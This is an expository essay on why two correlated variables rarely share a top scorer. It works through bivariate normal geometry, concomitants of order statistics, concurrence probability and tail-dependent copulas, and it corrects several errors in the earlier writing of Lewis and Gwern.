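# Why the tails come apart: correlated variables at their extremes

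## The observation and the statistics needed to state it

Two quantities can be correlated across a population even when different people rank highest on each. Tall people tend to be heavier than short people, yet the tallest person in a large town is seldom the heaviest. This pattern is informally called "the tails come apart". The tails are the ends of a distribution, where the few very high and very low scores lie. An imperfect correlation and a large enough population will usually produce the pattern, even without a hidden penalty for being extreme. The larger the population, the less often the same person ranks first on both measures. This matters to anyone who picks the top candidate on one measure but cares about another, as employers do with test scores and donors do with estimates of what a charity achieves.

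The pattern is visible even in a small data set. Lane's *Physical Strength and Job Performance*, a teaching case study from Rice University, examined how strength tests, including grip and arm strength, relate to the job performance of 147 workers. When each worker is plotted as a dot, with grip strength on the horizontal axis and arm strength on the vertical, the dots form a cloud that slants upwards to the right. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014), the post that gave the pattern its name, included a plot of grip against arm strength that is very probably this one. A commenter noticed in that plot that the person with the strongest arm ranked only fifth or sixth in grip.

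### Correlation, distance from the average and the ellipse

A correlation, written ρ, measures the strength of the linear relation between two variables on a scale from −1 to 1. Zero means no linear relation, and 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. OnlineStatBook's *Correlations*, a page from an online statistics textbook, gives 0.63 for workers' grip and arm strength, but only 0.17 for ratings of the same workers and their results on work simulations. The square of the correlation is the variance explained, which is the share of the variation in one variable that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. Grip strength accounts for about 40% of the variation in arm strength, so about 60% has to come from something that a grip test does not pick up, even though *Scatterplots*, another teaching page on the same data, describes the relationship as very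 strong.

Height is measured in centimetres and wealth in dollars, so comparing how extreme someone is on each requires a common unit. The usual one is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average. Percentiles express extremeness by rank, so someone at the 98th percentile scores above 98% of the population. If a variable follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, SDs above or below the average can be converted to percentiles and back. In that distribution, the share of people above a threshold shrinks by a larger factor with each additional SD. About 1 person in 6 lies more than 1 SD above the average, 1 in 44 more than 2 SD, 1 in 740 more than 3 SD and 1 in 32,000 more than 4 SD.

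The standard model for a pair of correlated variables is the bivariate normal, a bell curve in two dimensions. It is shaped like a hill that peaks where both variables are average, and its contours are ellipses. If x and y are the two scores in SDs from their averages, every contour satisfies x² − 2ρxy + y² = c for some constant c. At ρ = 0 the contours are circles, and as ρ approaches 1 they narrow towards a diagonal line. To explain why real data might look like this, a commenter on Lewis's post pointed to the central limit theorem, by which sums of many small independent influences tend towards a bell curve. If both variables are such sums and share some of their influences, the pair tends towards the bivariate normal.

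Lewis's picture depends on the ellipse having round ends, however narrow it gets, so that its rightmost point is not its highest point. At the rightmost point, y equals ρ times x. With the grip and arm correlation of 0.63, the contour that extends to 3 SD in grip strength does so where arm strength is only 1.9 SD, and vice versa, so the point where both equal 3 SD lies outside the contour.

The bulges are present even when the correlation is quite tight. The post's first plot compares the speed of baseball pitches leaving the hand with their speed crossing the plate. Lewis guesses that the share of variance explained is above 80%, yet the fastest balls out of the hand are not the fastest at the plate. Some individuals always fall outside a contour, and the sample has to be big enough to fill in the bulges on either side of the tip, which takes more data the tighter the correlation is. One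 of Lewis's plots, of the Old Faithful geyser, does come to a point, though Lewis suspects this is due to a single stray observation.

### Three claims under one phrase

People use the phrase for at least three different claims, and these have different causes and different sizes.

Taken literally, the observation is that the top scorer on X is rarely the top scorer on Y. The concurrence probability measures this effect. It is the chance that one individual in a sample of n has the highest score on both variables. It depends on the correlation and on n, and under the bivariate normal it falls as n grows.

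Regression to the mean says that people who are extreme on X are, on average, less extreme on Y. Under the bivariate normal, the expected score on Y is ρ times the score on X, so a worker 2 SD above average in grip is expected to be about 1.26 SD above average in arm strength. This proportion doesn't depend on sample size or on how extreme the score is, so it also applies to someone half an SD above average. Workers with exceptional arms likewise have less exceptional grips on average, so regression to the mean doesn't require anyone's strength to decline.

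Lewis's post mistakenly overstates the effect here by multiplying by R-square instead of the correlation, as a commenter pointed out. It gives an expected outcome of +2 SD for a factor at +4 SD when R-square is 0.5, meaning that the factor explains half the variance. The correlation is then 0.71, so the expected outcome is +2.8 SD. An expected outcome of +2 SD would require a correlation of 0.5, which explains only a quarter of the variance.

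Another claim is that the correlation is weaker among the elite, which is true in the strength data. *Restricted Range*, a page on the same 147 workers, gives a correlation of 0.47 for the 73 with the strongest grip, and OnlineStatBook gives 0.39 for those who scored above 140. The cause is range restriction. Dropping the workers with weaker grips removes much of the variation in grip, but the scatter in arm strength at any given level of grip stays about the same, so it makes up a larger share of the remaining variation in arm strength. This is not specific to the top of the range, since keeping only a middle slice of a scatterplot has the same effect, as one of Lewis's readers observed.

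One of these claims can be true when another is false. If grip and arm strength are positively correlated, then in a sample of two people the one with the stronger grip is more likely than not to have the stronger arm, yet regression to the mean is as strong as in a sample of a million. Under the bivariate normal, the same straight line best predicts arm strength from grip in the top and bottom halves, with the same typical error, so a lower correlation in the top half does not mean that grip predicts arm strength less accurately there.

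Writers still confuse the two. *Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart* (2026), a blog post, defines the phrase as a weaker correlation among the most extreme individuals, but a footnote treats a vanishing correlation in the joint tail as equivalent to the falling chance that one individual tops both lists. Both happen under the bivariate normal, but they are separate results about different quantities. A reader similarly misread Lewis's own early wording as a claim about correlations within slices of the population. Lewis conceded that the sentence was badly written and said the point was that extreme predictors seldom pick out the most extreme outcomes.

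Another reader's explanation, that the effect is just regression to the mean, is nearly right. But regression gives only the expected arm strength of the worker with the strongest grip. Whether that worker also has the strongest arm depends on the workers slightly further down the grip ranking. Each of them is unlikely to have the strongest arm, but there are many of them, and only one needs a stronger arm than the top gripper to take first place.

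### Where the name comes from

Lewis published the post on 1 August 2014 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning, under the name Thrasymachus. Lewis opens by worrying that everybody may already know all this, then asks why the pattern is so common. One possible explanation is that the trait that helps performance also has drawbacks at the extreme. Very tall basketball players may lose agility, for example, and tennis players who work on their serve may neglect the rest of their game. Lewis guessed that such trade-offs are common but found it implausible that every pair of correlated variables would have one, and so looked for a more general explanation.

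Lewis credited the graphical part of the answer to an essay by Grady Towers, most likely *IQ, Creativity and the Twisted Pear* (Towers, 1988), which appeared in the newsletter of a Mensa interest group. Towers drew similar elliptical scatterplots and also observed that the people with the highest IQs fall well short of the highest creative achievement, while the highest achievers have IQs below the maximum. Unlike Lewis, Towers held that IQ and creativity are related only up to an IQ of about 120, and that above this threshold there is no systematic relation between individual scores. The scatterplot would then be an ellipse joined to a circle, in the shape of a twisted pear. Lewis's version doesn't need the circle to explain the observation, because a plain ellipse, with the same linear relation all the way up, already puts the highest IQ and the highest achievement in different places.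 Deciding whether a threshold exists requires other evidence.

The statistics behind both essays are much older. Francis Galton described regression in the 1880s from the heights of parents and their adult children. The children of unusually tall parents were tall too, but on average they exceeded the mean height by only about two thirds as much as their parents did. Galton also noticed that lines drawn through equal counts in the table of heights formed ellipses. In the 1970s, H. A. David and other statisticians developed a theory of what David named concomitants. When a sample is ranked by X, the concomitant of a given rank is the Y score of whoever holds that rank. The arm strength of the worker with the strongest grip is a concomitant, so the mathematics for such cases was about four decades old when Lewis wrote.

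### What the ellipse leaves unexplained

A commenter objected that the ellipse doesn't explain why the tails come apart. The commenter argued that it only restates the observation as a shape, and that the cloud's rounded ends need explaining too. The commenter also objected to regression to the mean as an explanation, because runs of coin flips and inherited traits both regress, but for unrelated reasons that the label doesn't identify. The commenter did accept a different passage of Lewis's post, on the other causes of an outcome, as an explanation.

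Lewis illustrates this with a toy model in which wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness. The two traits are independent, normally distributed and equally weighted, so a person's wealth score is their sum in SDs. More intelligence always increases wealth, with no trade-off. Consider a population with ten people at +4 SD in intelligence. Because the traits are independent, these ten are on average ordinary in conscientiousness, and the most conscientious of them can expect to reach only about +1.5 SD. Around +3 SD in intelligence, there are a little over 400 people (Lewis puts it at about 500), and the most conscientious of 400 can expect to reach nearly +3 SD. If everyone sits exactly at +4 or +3 in intelligence, the highest wealth score is about 5.5 in the small group and about 6 in the large one. The +4 group is still richer by one point on average, but it has too few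 members to be likely to contain the richest person.

The same pattern appears when one starts from the outcome. Another commenter treated basketball ability as the sum of height and agility and asked how a player might reach a total above 4. The chance of exceeding +2 SD on both is about 5 in 10,000, while the chance of exceeding +3 SD in height and +1 SD in agility is about 2 in 10,000. Being very good on both is therefore more common than being extraordinary on one and fairly good on the other.

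The objection seems fair as far as causes go. The ellipse is still useful because, if we assume a bivariate normal distribution, it turns a correlation into definite distances. The explanation based on other causes does not do this by itself, but it also covers cases in which neither variable causes the other. For example, grip strength does not cause arm strength. Both presumably depend on body size and general fitness, and each also depends on separate factors, such as the build of the forearm or the worker's effort on the day of the test. To rank first on both tests, a worker has to be lucky in the shared factors and also in those particular to each test. If X is an attempt to measure Y, the part particular to X is measurement error, and the person with the highest reading will tend to be someone whose error raised their score.

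## How the top scorer on one variable does on the other

Suppose 1,000 people take two tests, X and Y, and the correlation between their scores is 0.5. Whoever comes first on X will probably do well on Y, but how well? David (1978, *Order Statistics and Nonparametric Statistics*) treated this as a selection problem and asked what rank candidates should expect on a later test, given their rank on an earlier one. Selection procedures often rely on a stand-in because it is easier to measure than what the selectors care about (Khorrami Chokami and Kratz 2023, *On the Relation Between Extremal Dependence and Concomitants*). For example, a breeder might choose rams by their genetic make-up, although what matters is their daughters' wool (Scaria 2003, *Concomitants of Order Statistics from Morgenstern Family*).

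### The normal model

If both scores are in SDs from their averages, the bivariate normal splits each person's Y score into two parts:

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) · ε

Here ε is a normal variable with mean 0 and SD 1 that is independent of X. It stands for everything that affects Y but is unrelated to X. The two weights keep the variance of Y (the square of its SD) at 1, with ρ² coming from X and 1 − ρ² from ε. At ρ = 0.5 the weights are 0.5 and 0.87, so a person's Y score depends more on ε than on X.

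Now rank everyone by X. Let X(r) be the score in place r, counting from the top, and let Y[r] be its concomitant, the Y score of the same person. The ranking uses only X, and X carries no information about ε. The top scorer's ε is therefore an ordinary draw, as likely to be below average as above it. This gives the mean and variance of the concomitant:

Mean of Y[r] = ρ · E[X(r)]

Variance of Y[r] = (1 − ρ²) + ρ² · Var[X(r)]

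E and Var are the mean and variance over many samples of the same size. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (Pham, 2020) credits both results to a 1974 paper by David and J. Galambos.

The first formula applies regression to the mean to the person in place r. On a scatterplot, the average Y score at each X score follows a line through the rightmost and leftmost points of the ellipse. Lewis originally drew this line along the diagonal, and corrected it after a reader objected. In the second formula, 1 − ρ² is the variance due to ε, and the remaining term, which is small, arises because the top X score varies from sample to sample. With 1,000 people, the variance of the top X score is about 0.12, so at ρ = 0.5 the top scorer's Y has a variance of 0.75 + 0.03 = 0.78 and an SD of 0.88. The SD for someone picked at random is 1, so knowing that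 a person came first on X narrows down their Y score only slightly.

Only the straight line depends on normality. Yang's *General Distribution Theory of the Concomitants of Order Statistics* (1977) gives the theory for other bivariate distributions. In general, the expected Y score of the person whose X score is X(r) is the average Y score among people with a given X score, averaged over the possible values of X(r).

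### How high the top score is

The formulas use the average highest score among n people. The normal distribution has no exact general formula for this average, but a rough argument shows how it grows with n. The top scorer should score near the value that only 1 person in n exceeds. The height of the bell curve falls as e^(−x²/2), and setting this equal to 1/n gives x = √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. This estimate is too high, because the share of people beyond a high score is smaller than e^(−x²/2).

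In *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, Gwern compared a dozen ways of computing the expected maximum and found √(2 ln n) very inaccurate in small samples. At n = 1,000 it gives 3.72 SD, but the true value is 3.24. The table shows the approximation, the true value, and the top scorer's average score on Y.

| Sample size n | √(2 ln n) | Average top score on X | Average Y of that person, ρ = 0.5 | Average Y of that person, ρ = 0.9 |
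|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.92 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 3.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 4.38 |

Each tenfold increase in the sample raises the expected highest score by less than the one before. Among ten billion people, more than are alive today, the expected highest score is only about 6.4 SD above the mean.

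As n grows, the variance of the top X score shrinks towards zero, and the top scorer's Y approaches a normal distribution with mean ρ√(2 ln n) and variance 1 − ρ². The mean keeps rising but the variance does not, so in a large enough sample the top scorer on X will almost certainly fall within any fixed top percentage on Y. At ρ = 0.5, the chance that the top scorer on X is in the top 1% on Y is about 21% in a sample of 1,000 and about 55% in a sample of a million. A reader conjectured this result in the comments on *Why the tails come apart*, though with less confidence for normal variables. Lewis disagreed after trying some simulations, replying that in the normal case the top scorer seems to stay at about the same percentile.

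### Why the average place is worse than the average score suggests

In the sample of 1,000 with ρ = 0.5, the top scorer on X averages 1.62 SD above the mean on Y. On average, about 112 others beat that person on Y, even though only about 53 people in 1,000 score above 1.62 SD.

This is because places are not evenly spaced along the scale of scores. The top scorer averages 1.62 on Y, with an SD of 0.88. If they score one SD above that average, at 2.50, about 6 people are ahead of them. If they score one SD below it, at 0.74, about 230 are. Those two counts average 118, but only about 53 people score above 1.62. A bad result moves the top scorer into the crowded middle of the distribution, where a small drop in score loses many places, while a good result can gain at most those 53 places. About half the time, the top scorer has no more than about 53 people ahead, so the median place is much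 better than the mean.

The general formula comes from comparing a person who scored x on X with a randomly chosen rival. The difference between their Y scores has mean ρx and variance 2 − ρ², because the rival's score has variance 1 and the person's score, given x, has variance 1 − ρ². On average, the person therefore beats a share Φ(ρx/√(2 − ρ²)) of rivals, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal population below z. Ignoring the variance in the person's own score would give Φ(ρx), which is too high for anyone above average on X. At ρ = 0.5, people at the 99th percentile on X have an average Y score at the 88th percentile, but their average percentile on Y is the 81st.

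David, O'Connell and Yang (1977) derived this as a limit for large samples in *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant*, and found that even modest samples need only small corrections. The limit applies to someone at a fixed percentile. For the top scorer, x varies from sample to sample, and no one else has a higher X score. Allowing for both gives the figure of 112.

With a stronger correlation, the top scorer on X ranks much higher on Y, but their average place is still lower than their average score suggests. At ρ = 0.9, they average 2.92 SD above the mean on Y, a score that fewer than two people in 1,000 exceed. Yet on average about 4.3 others score higher on Y, so the mean place is roughly fifth.

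In a larger sample, the top scorer on one variable has a better percentile on the other but a worse rank, on average. With ρ = 0.5 and a sample of 1,000, an average of about 11% of the others, or 110 people, score higher on the second variable. In a sample of a million, the average falls to about 3.4%, but that is about 34,000 people.

The grip and arm data fit this pattern. Among 147 workers, the highest score on either test should average 2.64 SD above the mean. With a correlation of 0.63, the worker with that score should average 1.66 SD above the mean on the other test, where the number of colleagues scoring higher would have a mean of about 14 and a median of about 7. The worker with the strongest arm ranked fifth or sixth in grip, which is not unusual.

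### Who overtakes the top scorer

The people who beat the top scorer on Y come mostly from further down the X ranking. In the sample of 1,000, the runner-up on X is on average about 0.3 SD behind, which at ρ = 0.5 lowers their expected Y score by only 0.15 SD. The scatter from ε is 0.87 SD for each person, so the runner-up has about a 45% chance of doing better on Y. David and Galambos also proved that, once their averages are subtracted, the Y scores of the top few become independent of one another as the sample grows. Each person near the top therefore has a nearly independent chance of beating the top scorer, which is one reason to test several top candidates.

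In Lewis's toy model, wealth is the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent. The model shows how the size of the pool affects the result. Each extra SD of intelligence adds one point of wealth anywhere on the scale, but the number of people above each successive SD falls by a growing factor. About 7 times as many people lie above +1 SD as above +2, 17 times as many above +2 as above +3, 43 times as many above +3 as above +4, and 110 times as many above +4 as above +5.

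If ten people are at exactly +4 SD in intelligence and a little over 400 are at exactly +3, the most conscientious person at +3 is one SD less intelligent than the most conscientious person at +4, but nearly 1.5 SD more conscientious.

If ten people are above +4 SD in intelligence, the population is about 316,000, and the highest score in it on any normal variable averages 4.6 SD. Wealth has a correlation of 0.71 with each of its two causes, intelligence and conscientiousness. The formula for the concomitant therefore gives the richest person an average of 0.71 × 4.6, or about +3.3 SD, in both. That person has only about a 16% chance of being one of the ten above +4 in intelligence, a 48% chance of being between +3 and +4, and a 36% chance of being below +3. The richest person therefore usually comes from the larger group below +4, and the chance that they are also the most intelligent is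 less than 16%.

The larger group does not always produce the richest person. In a population a hundred times as big, 1,000 people are above +4 in intelligence. If we again place everyone exactly at the thresholds, the most conscientious of 1,000 people at +4 averages +3.24 and the most conscientious of 43,000 at +3 averages +4.19. The gain in conscientiousness is now 0.95, slightly less than the point of intelligence lost. The tails still diverge, but further out. In intelligence, the smartest person in that population averages about +5.5 SD and the richest about +3.9 SD.

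One of Lewis's readers made a similar comparison for basketball, estimating that the best ten players among the 1,000 tallest Americans aged 20 to 34 would be about as good as the best ten among the next 100,000 tallest. An average height advantage of about four inches roughly balanced a pool 100 times as large. The larger pool would have to grow by another factor of 30 for its best ten to be clearly better. Height evidently matters a lot in basketball, and the more a factor matters, the larger a pool has to be to make up for its members having less of it.

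Another reader thought that sample size confused the explanation, since the effect would remain even with plenty of people at every height. Regression to the mean would remain, but equal groups would change who comes first. With ten people each at +4, +3 and +2 in Lewis's model, the best of each group would average about 5.5, 4.5 and 3.5 in wealth, so the wealthiest person would usually come from the +4 group. A reply in the same thread made this point, and added that enlarging the population doesn't produce equal groups, because it puts more people at +4 but also a smaller number at +5.

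### The gap in SDs and the angle between two variables

People who score x SD above average on X score, on average, ρx SD above average on Y, so the average gap between their two scores is (1 − ρ)x SD. At ρ = 0.5, the gap is half an SD for people at +1 SD on X, one SD at +2 and two SD at +4. The gap is proportional to the score on X at every level, including the extremes.

The gap looks more dramatic when we express it as rarity. About 1 person in 6 is above +1 SD, and the corresponding average on Y, +0.5, is a level that about 1 in 3 exceed. At +4 the comparison is between 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 44. (Lewis gives 1 in 15,000 for +4, which counts both tails of the distribution, next to a figure for +2 that counts only one.)

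Lewis explains the linear gap with geometry. Each person's X score, in SDs from the average, is one coordinate, so the scores of n people form a single arrow in n-dimensional space. Their Y scores form another arrow. A person's predicted Y score is their X score multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The cosine is never more than 1, so the prediction is never more extreme than the X score.

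The picture is correct, but *Why the tails come apart* takes the cosine to be the variance explained, ρ², when it is ρ. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the sum of the products of their coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. When the coordinates are deviations from the average, this is the definition of the correlation. Using ρ² instead of ρ leads to the post's mistaken prediction of +2 SD from +4 SD. Lewis's angle of 60 degrees has a cosine of 0.5, which matches that prediction, but the angle for a factor that explains half the variance is 45 degrees. The copy Lewis put on a personal website in January 2015 has the same error.

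Pham relies on the correct relation to search large databases for the item that best matches a query. The method represents the query and the items as arrows and projects them onto many random directions. Across these directions, the projections of the query and an item follow a bivariate normal distribution whose correlation is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Pham then takes the item's score in the direction where the query scores highest. This score is a concomitant, and dividing it by √(2 ln D), where D is the number of directions, gives an estimate of how well the item matches the query. The estimate is unbiased in the limit of many directions, which it would not be if the cosine were ρ².

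Lewis also guessed in a footnote that ρ² is the cosine of the angle between the two regression lines on a scatterplot, one predicting Y from X and the other X from Y. Lewis admitted to having no derivation, and the guess is wrong. With both variables in SDs, the lines have slopes ρ and 1/ρ, so the cosine of the angle between them is 2ρ/(1 + ρ²). At ρ = 0.5, the cosine is 0.8, while ρ² is 0.25.

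## The chance that one person tops both lists

In a group of 1,000 people whose scores on X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, there is about a 4% chance that the same person comes first on both. This chance is called the concurrence probability, a term from weather research. In *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2018) studied how often several weather stations record their heaviest rain on the same day, which would suggest that one large storm hit them all. The problem is the same if we replace days with people and stations with tests.

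### The formula

For two continuous variables, Dombry and colleagues give the chance as

p = n · E[F(X, Y)^(n−1)]

Here F(x, y) is the share of the population that scores below x on X and below y on Y. A person with scores x and y tops both lists exactly when each of the other n − 1 people scores lower on both. Each does so with probability F(x, y), so all of them do with probability F(x, y)^(n−1). E denotes the average of this probability over the scores the person might have. Any of the n people could top both lists, but at most one can do so at a time, so we multiply by n.

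The formula gives sensible answers in the two simplest cases. If X and Y are unrelated, it gives 1/n, because the top scorer on X is no more likely than anyone else to be first on Y. If the two variables rank everyone identically, it gives 1.

The chance that one person tops both lists depends only on the copula, the part of a joint distribution that concerns ranks. Replacing incomes with their logarithms changes the shape of the distribution but not anyone's rank, so the chance stays the same.

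### Small groups

With two people, the question is whether the one who is ahead on X is also ahead on Y. Under the bivariate normal, the gap between their X scores and the gap between their Y scores also have correlation ρ. The chance that both gaps favour the same person is

p = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

with the arcsine in radians. At ρ = 0.5 this is exactly 2/3. For two workers drawn at random from a population where grip and arm strength have a correlation of 0.63, it is 72%. Even at ρ = 0.9 it is only 86%, so about one pair in seven would still split the two first places.

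Larger groups have no comparably simple formula, so Gwern estimated the chance by simulating a million samples for each group size. At ρ = 0.25, the chance that one person topped both lists was 0.58 in a group of two, 0.179 in a group of ten and 0.111 in a group of twenty.

Gwern also searched for the correlation that would give an even chance that one person tops both lists. For two people, no correlation is needed. The required correlation is about 0.43 for three people, 0.78 for ten, 0.91 for a hundred and about 0.92 for 193, the largest group in the search. A correlation of 0.9 gives at least an even chance only in groups of up to about 70.

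The strength data fall well short of that. With 147 workers and a correlation of 0.63, the chance that one worker scores highest on both tests is about one in six.

First place on Y is still the most likely place for the top scorer on X. David and colleagues calculated the chance of each place in groups of nine, for ten correlations between 0.1 and 0.95. Lucas (1979), in *Ordering of Concomitants of Order Statistics, with Applications*, noted that in every case the top scorer on X was most likely to come first on Y, and that each lower place was less likely than the one above it. Lucas wanted to match people's X and Y scores when the record of who earned them is lost. The best guess is that the highest X and the highest Y belong to the same person, but when the correlation is weak, matching equal ranks may not be the best guess for people in the middle of the ranking.

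For normal variables with a positive correlation, this ordering of the places holds in groups of any size. In the group of 1,000 with ρ = 0.5, the top scorer on X places about 113th on Y on average, but is more likely to be first than in any other single place.

### How fast the chance falls

Sibuya (1960), in *Bivariate extreme statistics, I*, showed that normal variables are asymptotically independent whenever ρ is below 1. As de Carvalho and Ramos (2012) explain in *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II*, this means that among people who score above a high level on Y, the share who also score above it on X falls to zero as the level rises. The highest X and the highest Y in a large sample therefore behave almost as if they were unrelated.

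Dombry and colleagues proved that the concurrence probability tends to zero exactly when the two highest scores become independent in this limit. Under the bivariate normal, the chance of a double winner therefore tends to zero for any correlation below 1. The theorem doesn't specify how large the sample must be for that chance to become small, and according to *Maxima of a Triangular Array of Multivariate Gaussian Sequence* (2014), relying on the limit can seriously underestimate the chance of joint extremes in practice.

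The speed comes from work on records. Suppose that people take the two tests one after another, and count someone as a record only if they beat everyone before them on both. Dombry, Falk and Zott (2015), in *On Functional Records and Champions*, show that the concurrence probability is n times the chance that the nth person is such a record. The reason is that a double winner is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue. Gnedin (1998), in *Records from a multivariate normal sample*, studied the chance of a record for normal variables, and Hwang and Tsai (2010), in *Multivariate records based on dominance*, state the resulting rate. For two variables with a correlation from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplying that rate by n gives

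p ≈ constant × n^(−(1−ρ)/(1+ρ)) × (log n)^(−ρ/(1+ρ))

A rough argument explains the power of n. The highest score in a sample of n is near t = √(2 ln n), so a double winner must score near t on both variables. The height of the two-dimensional bell curve there is proportional to e^(−t²/(1+ρ)), which equals n^(−2/(1+ρ)). Any of the n people could be the double winner, so the chance scales roughly as n × n^(−2/(1+ρ)), which simplifies to n^(−(1−ρ)/(1+ρ)). The logarithm comes from a more careful treatment of the tail.

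The table gives the exponent for four correlations, along with the chance itself, calculated numerically from the formula for p.

| Correlation ρ | Exponent (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) | Chance at n = 1,000 | Chance at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 1/9 | 22% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 1/19 | 38% | 21% |

Ignoring the logarithm, making the population a thousand times larger divides the chance by 1,000 when the variables are unrelated, by 10 at ρ = 0.5 and by only about 1.4 at ρ = 0.9. The logarithm lowers the chance a little further. At a high correlation, the chance falls so slowly that one person would lead both lists about a fifth of the time even in a city of a million people.

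The rate describes how the chance changes with n, but calculating the chance itself also requires a constant. *On asymptotics of multivariate integrals with applications to records* (2002) derives the exact rate for two or more normal variables. At ρ = 0.5 the constant is about 0.91, which gives a chance of 4.8% in a group of 1,000, close to the 4.4% in the table. At higher correlations, the approximation needs much larger samples to be this accurate.

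The correlation has to rise as the group grows to keep the chance from falling. In 1989 Hüsler and Reiss showed that the highest scores on two normal variables can stay dependent as n increases, but the gap between ρ and 1 has to shrink in proportion to 1/log n. Extending Gwern's simulations at this rate suggests that an even chance requires a correlation of about 0.94 in a group of 1,000 and about 0.97 in a group of a million.

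### Why the chance does not approach 1/n

Sibuya's theorem implies that the chance of a double winner goes to zero as n increases, but not how quickly. It is consistent with both 1/n and the much larger n^(−1/3). The theorem therefore doesn't support the common claim that the chance approaches 1/n, as if the correlation eventually made no difference. Gwern draws this conclusion from the theorem, describing the correlation as a constant-factor boost that fades as n increases.

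Gwern's own simulations suggest the opposite. At ρ = 0.25, the chance that one person tops both lists is 1.16 times the 1/n expected from luck alone for two people, 1.79 times for ten and 2.22 times for twenty. Gnedin's rate implies that, for any positive correlation, this ratio grows without limit as the group gets larger. At ρ = 0.5, it is about 44 in a group of 1,000 and more than 3,000 in a group of a million. Correlation therefore multiplies the chance of a double winner by more in larger groups, even though double winners become rarer.

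The mistake also affects practical estimates. In a sample of a million with a correlation of 0.95, the chance that one person tops both lists is about one in three, but Gwern calls it near-impossible.

The confusion may come partly from a formula that Gwern reports for a different distribution, the Ali-Mikhail-Haq copula, which approximates the normal for correlations between 0 and 0.5. The chance given by this formula does behave like a constant divided by n. When the normal correlation is 0.5, the formula gives 2/(n + 1), which is nearly 2/n in a large group.

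The two distributions give exactly the same chance for two people, because Gwern matches them on Kendall's tau, a measure of how often two randomly chosen people come in the same order on both lists. They diverge as the group grows. At a normal correlation of 0.25, the Ali-Mikhail-Haq chance is 1.16 times 1/n for two people, 1.47 times for ten and 1.54 times for twenty, and the multiple levels off at about 1.6. At a normal correlation of 0.5, the Ali-Mikhail-Haq chance in a group of 1,000 is 0.2%, while the normal chance is 4.4%.

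The two distributions differ in the upper tail. With the copula that matches a correlation of 0.5, people in the top 1% on both variables are about twice as common as they would be if the variables were unrelated, and the factor stays at about two for the top 0.1% and beyond. Under the normal distribution, the factor is about 13 for the top 1% and keeps rising as the cutoff gets stricter. Both distributions are asymptotically independent, so one person topping both lists eventually becomes rare under either, but a formula for the rate under one doesn't apply to the other.

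### What different winners say about the relationship

Gwern draws a practical lesson that doesn't depend on the mistaken rate. A selection procedure that requires the top score on every trait will usually reject the best candidate overall, who seldom comes first on all of them and may not come first on any. It also treats second place as no better than last. Someone who wants a good all-rounder should consider how high the candidates score rather than whether they come first.

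By the same reasoning, finding that the best person at A is not the best at B is very weak evidence that A doesn't matter to B, though people often argue this way. Gwern points out that different people can come first at any correlation short of 1, and that even at 0.9999 they will if the sample is large enough, although the chance is only about 5% among ten billion people. At ρ = 0.9, A explains 81% of the variance in B, yet in a group of 1,000 different people come first 62% of the time. If A and B were unrelated, this would happen 99.9% of the time. Different winners are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely when A has nothing to do with B as when it explains most of the variance in B. At ρ = 0.5 different people come first about 96% of the time, which is almost as often as when A and B are unrelated.

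## Tail dependence: when extremes do coincide

Under the bivariate normal, the chance that one person tops both lists falls towards zero as the group grows, for any correlation below 1. Other joint distributions behave differently, even when the overall relationship is equally strong. With a normal correlation of 0.5, two randomly chosen people come in the same order on both lists two times in three, and the Gumbel distribution, described below, can be set to match this. In a group of a million, however, one person tops both lists 0.4% of the time under the normal distribution and 33% of the time under the Gumbel. How often the extremes coincide therefore depends on how the two variables are linked at their upper ends, which a correlation doesn't measure.

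### Separating ranks from scores

A joint distribution combines the distribution of each variable on its own with a copula, which describes how their ranks are related. We find the copula by replacing each score with its percentile, written as a fraction. This spreads both variables evenly between 0 and 1, leaving only the relationship between their ranks. The copula C(u, v) is the share of people who are below percentile u on X and percentile v on Y.

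*The Devil Is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) explains Abe Sklar's theorem, which is behind this. If X and Y have marginal distributions F and G, their joint distribution is C(F(x), G(y)) for some copula C, which is unique if X and Y are continuous. Conversely, any copula can join any two marginal distributions.

The chance of a double winner depends only on the copula, as does every other statement about ranks. Taking logarithms of income therefore changes none of them, but it does change the correlation, which depends on the scores themselves.

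Donnelly and Embrechts drew 5,000 points from each of two distributions. In both, each variable was normal on its own and the correlation was about 0.7. The sample from the normal copula formed the usual ellipse, while the sample from the Gumbel copula formed a teardrop with its point at the upper right. The ellipse had 43 points above 2 SD on both variables, and the teardrop had 70. Above 3 SD on both, the counts were 1 and 5, which are small but close to the averages the copulas imply, 1.1 and 4.0.

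### Two measures of joint extremes

The tail dependence coefficient, λ, is based on the share of people in the top 1% on X who are also in the top 1% on Y. It is the limit of this share as the cutoff shrinks from 1% to 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. For the normal copula, λ is zero at every correlation below 1. This is Sibuya's result, and it is why the same person rarely ranks first on both X and Y in a large group.

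The Student t distribution resembles the normal but produces more extreme values. A number ν, its degrees of freedom, controls how many: the smaller ν is, the more there are, and as ν grows the distribution approaches the normal. The copula of a Student t pair has

λ = 2 · t_{ν+1}(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

where t_{ν+1}(z) is the share of a Student t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom that lies below z. At ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, λ is about 0.25.

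The Gumbel copula, also known as the logistic, has a parameter α that runs from 1 (unrelated) down towards 0 (identical rankings). If both percentiles equal q, then C(q, q) = q^(2^α). For a small top share t, about 2^α · t of the population is therefore in the top t on at least one variable. The two top groups have shares that add up to 2t, so about (2 − 2^α) · t of the population is in both. Dividing by t gives λ = 2 − 2^α.

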